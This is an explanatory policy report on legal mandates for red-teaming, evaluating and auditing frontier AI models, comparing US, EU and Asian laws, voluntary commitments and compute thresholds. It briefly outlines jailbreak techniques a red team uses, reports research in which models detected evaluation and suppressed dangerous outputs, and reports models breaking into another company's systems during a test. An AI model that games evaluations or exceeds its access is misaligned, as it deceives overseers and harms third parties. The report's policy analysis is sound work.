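# Mandatory red-teaming, evaluation and audit of powerful AI models: who is covered, what is reported and how it is enforced

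## What red-teaming, evaluation and audit are, and which laws require them

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous abilities before release. For most of the field's history this testing was voluntary, and companies chose their own methods and could keep the results private. Since 2023, governments in the United States, the European Union and parts of Asia have made some of this testing a legal requirement, and more bills are pending. The laws differ greatly in what they require. These differences are hard to see because people use "testing", "red-teaming", "evaluation", "audit" and "review" almost interchangeably, although a company can do any one of these without doing the others.

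### Three activities

Suppose a company has trained a language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks. The company wants to know whether the model could help someone without scientific training to make a biological weapon. (The case and its figures are fictional.)

The company starts with red-teaming, a name borrowed from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. It hires a few virologists and some people who are good at getting models to answer questions they normally refuse. For three weeks the team attacks the model by rewording refused questions, splitting a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces, and switching languages. It finds nine methods that work. Each one proves that the safeguards can fail, but this doesn't show how often they fail in ordinary use. If a team finds nothing, it may have lacked the time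 or skill to find a method that works.

The evaluation is more like an exam. The company gives the model 200 questions about laboratory troubleshooting, usually with its refusals switched off, and marks the answers against a fixed key. The model scores 61%, while practising biologists average 45%. The company's safety framework, its written policy on which results count as dangerous and what it then does, sets the threshold at 50%, so the model has crossed it. Someone else can repeat this test or run it on next year's model, which is hard to do with a red-team exercise. But the score reflects only the abilities the questions cover, and it depends on how hard the testers worked to draw them out. Models can also distort the results. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) reports research by OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing organisation Apollo Research in which frontier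 models detected that they were being evaluated and suppressed dangerous outputs.

An auditor examines the company and does not have to question the model. She reads internal records, interviews staff and compares what she finds with the company's claims. In this example, the framework allows release above the 50% line only once the company has closed every hole that the red team found. The auditor discovers that the company closed seven of the nine holes, and that the evaluation used a version of the model a month older than the one released. Neither fact can be inferred from the 61% figure. To find such things, she needs access to non-public information. She must also come from outside the company; an internal audit department's work may be useful, but it is not an audit in this sense.

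Audits come in two kinds, and a drafter has to choose one or require both. A pending federal bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), distinguishes them. A "compliance audit" checks whether a developer has substantially followed its own framework. An "assessment" checks whether the framework, the company's governance and its mitigations are adequate to the risk. The fictional company could have easily passed a compliance audit if it had set its danger line at 95%. A law that requires only "an audit" can be satisfied by a compliance audit, which is easier to pass.

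Legal definitions do not always keep these categories separate. The American legal history begins with Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which defined AI red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities. That definition is broad enough to include much of what an engineer would call evaluation.

### Four legal duties

A law can impose four duties on a developer: to test its models, publish information about them, report to government, and submit to an outside check.

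Article 55 of the EU AI Act directly requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. California's SB 53 requires testing indirectly, by obliging large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to cover how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, so some testing follows, but the developer decides which tests to run and how hard they are. Under a third approach, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, the government would do the testing and developers would have to hand over their models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a compulsory evaluation programme inside the Department of Energy that models would have to go through before reaching the market.

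Publishing and reporting to government are both forms of disclosure, but they have different audiences and so different contents. Rivals, journalists and malicious users can read a published framework or test summary, so developers leave things out, often for good reasons. A report to government can be confidential and include those details. It can cover test results, incidents such as the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), or both. A law may require developers to report incidents within days without requiring them to report test results.

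The outsider in the fourth duty may be a private auditor, a government agency, or an independent verification organization (IVO) that a government licenses for the work. They differ in access, expertise and incentives, but each can contradict the developer.

Any of the four can exist without the others. The 2023 order is the clearest American case of reporting without testing. According to the Federal Register (2024), companies had to give the government the results of any red-team testing "that the company has conducted" on matters such as biological weapons, so a company that had done no testing had little to report. The order did anticipate federal guidance on how to test, but requiring developers to report test results without requiring them to test arguably rewards them for not testing.

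SB 53 requires publication and reports to the state, but no audit. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would require developers of powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or stop them, a duty outside the four. It would also require them to report incidents, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), but the published accounts of the bill mention no duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. Under the American AI Security Act, another House bill, a federal agency would examine models before release, but the public might never learn what it found. California's AB 1405, also a bill, would have the state enrol AI auditors and set rules for their conduct, but would not require any developer to hire one.

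The fictional company illustrates what each gap means in practice. If the law requires only testing, the company can keep the 61% result to itself. If the law also requires publication, the company writes its own account and can leave out the two open holes. Reporting gives officials the same account, and they can ask questions if they have staff who know what to ask. Only the auditor was in a position to notice that the company had tested the wrong version, and she would have had nothing to examine if no one had run a test.

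### "Dual-use", "frontier" and "systemic risk" models

A mandate also needs a name for the models it covers. Three are in use, and they pick out different sets. The oldest is the "dual-use foundation model" of Executive Order 14110. ("Dual-use" is an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses.) The Federal Register quotes the definition, which has five elements:

1. The model is "trained on broad data". This excludes narrow systems, such as a model that has seen nothing but protein sequences, even though one of those might matter a good deal for biological weapons. The order partly made up for this with a separate computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.
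2. It "generally uses self-supervision", meaning that it learns by predicting missing parts of its data, without human labels. The word "generally" keeps this from being a strict condition.
3. It has "at least tens of billions of parameters", parameters being the learned numbers inside the model. A small model falls outside however capable it is, and developers have become better at making small models capable.
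4. It is "applicable across a wide range of contexts".
5. It shows high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health and safety, or "could be easily modified" to do so.

The fifth element matters most. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of software flaws; and evading human control through deception. It also said that safeguards do not take a model out of the definition. The fictional model above would count even if its refusals held against every attack, because it would still have the ability.

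This captures what people worry about, but it is hard to administer. A developer would have to test whether a model met the fifth element before knowing whether the law applied. The order therefore let the Commerce Department set technical conditions, in practice an amount of computing, to determine who had to report.

The newer American laws use the amount of computation in training to define which models they cover. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (trained on broad data, general in its output, adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the US House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act uses almost the same words. The definition does not mention parameter count or danger. A separate definition of "catastrophic risk" governs what the developer must assess. This makes it easy for a developer to check whether a model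 is covered, but the test includes harmless models above the threshold and misses dangerous ones below it.

The European Union's "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" lies somewhere between the two. The AI Act requires such a model to be general and to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a lower threshold, but its provider can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The Act covers a wider range of risks, including harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and takes into account a model's reach in the European market.

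A model with 100 billion parameters that was trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and does very well on the biology exam would fit the wording of the 2023 definition. It would not be a frontier model under California law, but EU law would presume that it carries systemic risk.

The EU phrase is also easy to confuse with "high-risk AI system", the Act's term for systems used in sensitive settings such as hiring or medical devices. Those systems have their own rules. Mills links the duty to evaluate models to high-risk AI in one passage and, correctly, to general-purpose models in another.

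### From the 2023 order to the bills of 2026

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of powerful AI models to report to the federal government. In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models. That September it proposed a rule for regular reporting, but it never finalized the rule. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the only federal reporting duty aimed at these models.

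The European Union chose legislation, which was slower. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

California tried to go further than either. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, contained all four duties, including annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, regardless of where they were used, and that it could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report shaped SB 53, which he signed a year later.

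In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how California is implementing SB 53, Ziosi (2026) describes the theory behind the law. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence, and government bodies then verify their claims. The law is weaker on verification because it doesn't require audits, and Ziosi acknowledges that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". A more charitable reading is that the law was meant to gather evidence before stricter rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends it on roughly those lines, arguing that mandated transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

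New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. In the spring of 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which restored the requirement for independent third-party audits that California had dropped. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary from the privacy professionals' association, identifies this requirement as the main difference between the Illinois bill and its two predecessors. All three bills were law by October 2026.

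Congress has passed nothing comparable. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers may give the government early access to their models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. Two days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Only part of the draft concerned the safety of advanced models, though the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* judged that part the most important for many developers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors split the draft into eleven bills so that each could go to the committee with authority over its subject. The part on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act.

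In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The FRONTIER Act was introduced in the House as H.R. 9925 the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler followed on 10 November with the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their models before release. Some other proposals contain none of the four duties. The Stop Rogue AI Act, for example, would direct a federal standards body to write guidelines for controlling AI agents, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers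 pushing?* (2026) explains.

All these federal bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, with wider incident reporting and new audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors, and that she may proceed without Obernolte. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which probably makes some mandate more likely. It is hard to say which one, because AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus in early December on the core ideas of a final bill.

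### The instruments compared

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires operators of systems trained with more than a set amount of computation to identify, assess and mitigate risks across the system's life, and to submit the results to the science ministry. This is testing only in a loose sense, and the article doesn't require operators to publish the results or undergo an outside audit. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers of public services that can influence opinion to complete a security assessment and file with the regulator. The assessment deals largely with unlawful content, so a provider could pass it without learning whether its model could help someone make biological weapons.

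Australia's proposed AI Standards legislation would require frontier companies to allow independent evaluation of their models and to notify the government quickly of incidents, according to a short trade-press article (Mills). The bill's wording could well turn out narrower.

In the table, "via framework" means the developer must follow a testing policy that it largely writes itself. A dash means the instrument contains no such duty or, for a pending bill, that published descriptions mention none. The legislative session for the two California bills at the bottom has closed, so each bill has failed unless the governor signed it by 30 September 2026. No signature is confirmed for either.

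| Instrument | Date | Status, December 2026 | Test | Publish | Report to government | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | – | – | Yes | – |
| EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | August 2024 | In force | Yes | Summary of training content only | Yes | If the Commission opens an evaluation |
| California SB 1047 | August 2024 | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
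| California SB 53 | September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Via framework | Yes | Yes | – |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Via framework | Yes | Yes | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Spring 2026 | Enacted | Via framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US executive order on advanced AI security | June 2026 | In effect; participation is voluntary | – | – | – | – |
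| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 2026 | In House committees; rewrite under way | Via framework, with federal minimum rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | Pending in the House | – | – | Incidents | By officials, after a shutdown order |
| American AI Security Act | November 2026 | In House committees | By the NSA | – | Yes | By the NSA |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | January 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Risk assessment | – | Yes | – |
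| China, Interim Measures for generative AI | August 2023 | In force | Security assessment | – | Yes | Regulator reviews the filing |
| Australia, AI Standards legislation | 2026 | Not passed | By independent evaluators | – | Incidents | Yes |
| California SB 813 | 2025 | No enactment confirmed | – | – | – | Voluntary certification by private bodies |
| California AB 1405 | 2025 | No enactment confirmed | – | – | – | Rules for auditors only |

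## What voluntary commitments have delivered

Many of the duties in these laws began as voluntary commitments. Between 2023 and 2026, the leading developers promised governments and the public that they would test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the model weights and let outsiders examine the models, mostly without any law requiring it. Their record of keeping these promises is the best available evidence of what a mandate would add.

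### What the companies promised

The White House secured the first set of promises in July 2023, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The three-page document contains eight commitments. The most relevant here is to red-team models, using both company staff and outsiders, for risks that include biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harm to society. The other seven cover sharing information about risks, securing unreleased weights, paying outsiders who report flaws, watermarking, public reporting, research on societal risks, and using AI on problems such as climate change.

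The commitments cover only new models. Under the July text, a model was in scope if it was more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, so the commitments did not apply to a model that only matched those of the company's rivals. Under the September version, the comparison was with the company's own most advanced model. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force, and it is unclear whether a state law such as SB 53 is enough to end them.

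Outsiders can check whether a company has published a safety report or opened a bounty scheme, but not whether it has done enough red-teaming, because the commitments don't define what counts as enough. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House also created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did. A company that broke a commitment risked bad publicity and perhaps a claim that it had misled consumers, but it faced no penalty for the breach itself.

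Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. This group was more international and included Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and the Chinese developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI. The signers promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promise to publish is the easiest of the period to check because it had a deadline. The other terms leave more to the companies, which choose their own thresholds and promised only to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking their models. Again, the commitments set no consequence for a breach.

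The frameworks are the third kind of promise. Those listed by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, include frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. A framework should turn a general promise to test into specific tests and responses. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of developers by outside experts, reports that the thresholds are rarely numerical. The fictional company set its threshold at 50%, but real frameworks more often describe theirs in words, for instance as significant help to someone with basic training, and the company's own staff decide whether a test result fits the description.

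It is also often unclear who inside the company makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, which advises on these decisions. Google DeepMind has not made clear which internal body could halt a release against its executives' wishes, and Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment. Until SB 53 and its successors legally required companies to follow their frameworks, a company that ignored its own framework faced mainly criticism.

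The most recent set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that it fits on one page. It has four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems or otherwise gaining access in unintended ways.
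2. An internal team that checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the third layer, under which an outsider assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so in the FRONTIER Act's terms this is closer to a compliance audit than to an assessment. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the text sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. None of the four layers involves publishing the auditor's findings or sending them to the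 government.

At first the Accord had no deadlines either. The White House supplied some after meeting the signers on 3 December, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. Outsiders can check that a company has hired an auditor if it names the firm. There is no penalty for missing a deadline. According to Crowell & Moring, Trump described the approach as "self-policing". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary. Trump's executive order of June 2026 is also voluntary, and according to Newsday it lets the government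 vet models for up to a month before release.

### What the scoring studies found

To test the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the text. Examples include whether the company red-teams its models internally and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats. With 16 companies, this made 480 judgements. Two of the researchers scored each one independently and had to support the score with a quotation and a source. They counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports.

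The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 out of 30, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). IBM scored 53.3%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50.0% each, and Cohere 43.4%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 36.7%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13.3%.

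The results on testing are weaker than these totals suggest. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that their red-teaming covered every risk area the commitment lists. They were also the only companies to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Half the companies scored zero on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, which is odd because a company gains little from a bounty scheme that nobody knows about.

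Companies scored worst on the security of model weights. Eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The average is 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results section, but only the lower figure matches the individual scores. This result shows the limits of the method most clearly, because a zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company with excellent security has a good reason not to publish the details. Wang and colleagues accept this, but add that each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without revealing anything sensitive.

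The scoring method can also overstate what companies have done. The highest average score, 92.2%, was for watermarking and other ways to trace AI-generated content, where many companies met the indicators because they build no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. Every company got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because all of them belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. Meta got its point for protecting children because it partnered with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect. The researchers chose to credit any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing.

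The scores also don't show what the commitments caused. Every company reports its models' capabilities, which it would do anyway to sell them. The seven companies that signed first average 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the September group, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to what the White House wanted. They also recount an earlier check by MIT Technology Review, which asked the seven original signers after a year what they had done. Six answered, and the magazine found red-teaming and watermarking but less progress on information sharing and public reporting. Both checks suggest that companies did most where they had other reasons to act, though neither can prove it.

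The AI Safety Index is newer and broader. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in each domain, and the overall score is the average of those grades on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0. The experts chose how to weight the indicators within each domain.

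| Company | White House commitments, scored on evidence to December 2024 | AI Safety Index overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 76.7% (Google) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | Yes |
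| Z.ai | Did not sign | D- (0.88) | F | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D- (0.87) | F | D- | No |
| xAI | Did not sign | F (0.65) | D- | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

(The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, its table a C. The C is consistent with how it converts the other scores.)

The risk assessment column is the most useful for a drafter because it covers tests that companies have carried out, whereas the frameworks column covers what they have written down. It is based on three findings. No company had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on whether people with the model do better at a dangerous task than people without it. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations. Models also got little scrutiny before their developers began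 using them internally. OpenAI was the only developer to say how its external testing related to internal use, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

The overall grades warrant more caution. They combine testing with matters such as military contracts, child safety and watermarking, which are little evidence of whether a company kept a promise to red-team. The institute campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, and some indicators reflect this. A company gains credit for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and for answering the institute's own survey. The gap between the top four companies and the rest is large enough to be meaningful despite these objections, but the difference between OpenAI and Google DeepMind may well not be.

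Both studies share a weakness, which is that they mostly measure disclosure. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A developer that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing would score badly in either study, while one that describes poor tests at length could score fairly well. The scores are fair evidence that many companies have not shown they kept their commitments. They are much weaker evidence of how safe the models are, which someone with access to internal records would have to determine.

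### How the promises fail

The failures fall into five kinds, and each leaves a different trace for an outsider to find.

Five of the nine companies in the Index did not sign the 2023 commitments, and of those five only xAI joined the Accord. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but did not join the Accord. These gaps are visible in the lists of signers, but a company can also sign and then not comply. Mistral and Z.ai both promised in Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025, and in mid-2026 the institute found none from either. These are among the clearest broken promises on record, and neither company faced consequences.

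Vague terms are harder to spot, because a vague promise can look precise until somebody tries to apply it. One sign is that careful readers disagree about what it means. The two scorers in the White House study read the same documents but differed on 117 of their 480 judgements, partly because they could not tell what a commitment required of a given company. Another sign is that a company decides it was never covered. In 2023 the signers agreed to publish reports on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but published a safety document only about three weeks later, saying that the release was experimental, though it was also advertising the model as its most intelligent. That April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the report that usually sets out a model's safety tests, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. OpenAI's reason is more defensible,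 but in both cases the company decided for itself whether it had to publish a report.

Comparing dated versions of the same document shows how companies have revised their commitments unilaterally. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Under version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025. Its revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it promised to confirm first that the danger had changed and to disclose any adjustment publicly.

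The Future of Life Institute adds that Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its safety framework and that Meta has also backtracked. All four companies had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds, and the revisions are hard to reconcile with that promise. One of the institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That seems harsh, since the same panel graded Anthropic's framework highest and the company had added outside reviews of its risk reports. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) makes a more useful point for legislators, which is that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

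Without an outside check, nobody else can confirm a company's report that it ran a test and that the model passed. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years, said that nobody forces the companies to work with outside experts and that "They kind of write their own rules" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Outside testing does take place, but the Index reviewers found that its independence is limited. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their testers, and other companies disclose little about whether theirs are free to publish. Anthropic promises third-party reviews in its framework, but one reviewer found no independent audit of its evaluations. Both can be true because a review of whether a company has followed its procedures need not cover the tests themselves.

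The Accord's external auditors might narrow this gap, depending on how much access they get and whether anyone beyond the companies' boards reads their reports. The Accord leaves both matters to the companies. The critics AP interviewed in December think time is short. Nat Purser works on US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, the nonprofit Brundage founded, which favours compulsory audits. She argued that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful, because it is getting more difficult to understand why they act as they do.

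Competitive pressure contributed to several of these failures and is the hardest cause to observe, because a company that drops a test to keep up with a rival's release is unlikely to announce it. The pressure is visible in the conditional clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments, and in the calls for restraint that leading companies made in the first half of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. As the Future of Life Institute points out, these offers would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on verifiable terms, and the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to lift it.

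If a safeguard is costly and rivals do without it, a company that voluntarily promises to keep it puts itself at a disadvantage. Companies have used this reasoning to explain weakening their pledges, and it holds even if they are insincere. It is also one of the better arguments for a mandate, because a legal duty removes the disadvantage among developers the law can reach. The disadvantage remains against developers beyond its reach, so companies can still cite them to make the same argument.

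### What voluntary commitments do well

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, three months before Executive Order 14110 and almost two and a half years before SB 53 took effect. The Accord is a thin document, but if the signers keep to the December timetable, each will have an outside auditor about three months after signing. Congress has debated audits for much longer without requiring any. Because AI changes so quickly, a weak arrangement now may be worth more than a strong one in three years, provided it doesn't become a reason to stop there. The Accord itself states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

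Voluntary commitments also leave room to experiment. Wang and colleagues, who are not advocates of such commitments, grant that they let companies try different ways of meeting the same goal, pursue aims other than minimizing legal risk, and use one approach across countries with different laws. This flexibility mattered in 2023, when nobody knew how to test a language model for help with biological weapons. Any method written into law then would have been a bad one. The argument has lost some of its force as methods have settled, but it still applies to newer problems, such as how to examine a model that a company is already using internally.

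Candour is a more speculative benefit of voluntary commitments. A company's lawyers will review a document differently if a regulator can use it as evidence, and they may remove a frank account of a worrying test. The Index offers some support for this. OpenAI told a campaigning nonprofit that its outside testing had finished only after broad internal use, although no law required this admission and it reflects badly on the company. The reviewers also praised Alibaba Cloud for being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. But four of the nine companies sent no answers, including xAI, which had taken part in earlier editions. Voluntary candour tends to come from companies already inclined to be open, and regulators have more need of information about the others.

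Commercial pressure may provide some of the enforcement that the 2023 commitments lacked, because customers, insurers and investors can withhold money from developers. Brundage told Kahn that large customers could ask for audits before buying a model, insurers could make audits a condition of cover, and investors might want them before putting billions into a developer. These are forecasts, and Brundage runs an institute that promotes auditing.

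The most solid achievement of voluntary practice is giving legislators something to copy. Companies were writing safety frameworks before any statute mentioned them. California, New York and Illinois then made these frameworks compulsory for large developers, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models contains much that the leading companies already did, including testing by outsiders. Some of the recent improvement in voluntary practice is probably due to the laws, since the Future of Life Institute observes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

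SB 53 requires a developer to follow a framework that the developer writes and may rewrite. If a company uses the same document as its public promise and its legal framework, weakening the promise also lowers the standard that California can enforce.

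## Which developers a mandate covers

A duty to write and follow a safety framework matters only if it applies to the developers whose models are dangerous. Drafters can select developers based on the computation used to train their models, their revenue, their spending on AI or their models' measured abilities, or they can let an official designate them. Most laws combine two or three of these tests.

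California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend changes to the legislature. According to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to them, whether this is simple to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Drafters also need a test for coverage that identifies the dangerous models. No test does well on all four criteria. Training compute, the most common choice, does fairly well on the first three but measures danger only indirectly.

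### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while a model learns. A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Predicting one token takes about two operations for each of the model's parameters, a multiplication and an addition, and learning from the error takes about four more. This gives the standard estimate:

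training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A hypothetical model with 10^12 parameters and 4 × 10^13 training tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 4 × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^26 operations to train, which is above every compute threshold in the laws and bills discussed here.

Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these "active" parameters enter the formula. For a smaller, hypothetical model with 5 × 10^10 active parameters and 3.5 × 10^13 training tokens, the estimate is about 1.05 × 10^25. That is 5% above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and far below the American threshold of 10^26. With 3.3 × 10^13 tokens, the estimate would be 9.9 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. The formula is a rule of thumb that leaves out some of the computation, so a developer this close to a threshold needs a more accurate count, which it could get by multiplying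 the number of chips by their running time and the speed they achieved.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain why regulators favor training compute as a measure. Compute rises with both model size and the amount of data, so regulators can set one threshold instead of two. Developers can also estimate compute fairly easily.

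Training usually continues after the initial run. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards successful attempts. California, New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act all add the computation for both to that of the initial run. If a model takes 8 × 10^25 operations in the initial run and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and its developer crosses the 10^26 threshold only during reinforcement learning. The EU also uses a cumulative total.

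These American texts do not state explicitly whether the computation used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning counts towards the threshold, which could determine whether a developer is covered. Generating attempts takes much of the computation in reinforcement learning, but the model learns only after the developer scores them. If two-thirds of the later 3 × 10^25 operations went into attempts and the developer left them out, the total would be 9 × 10^25, below the threshold. The broad wording in the statutes probably includes the attempts, but a drafter could settle the question in one line. The same goes for computation that another model uses to write the training data.

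### The thresholds

| Instrument | Compute test | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Over 10^26 operations; over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year, for a "large frontier developer" |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Same as California |
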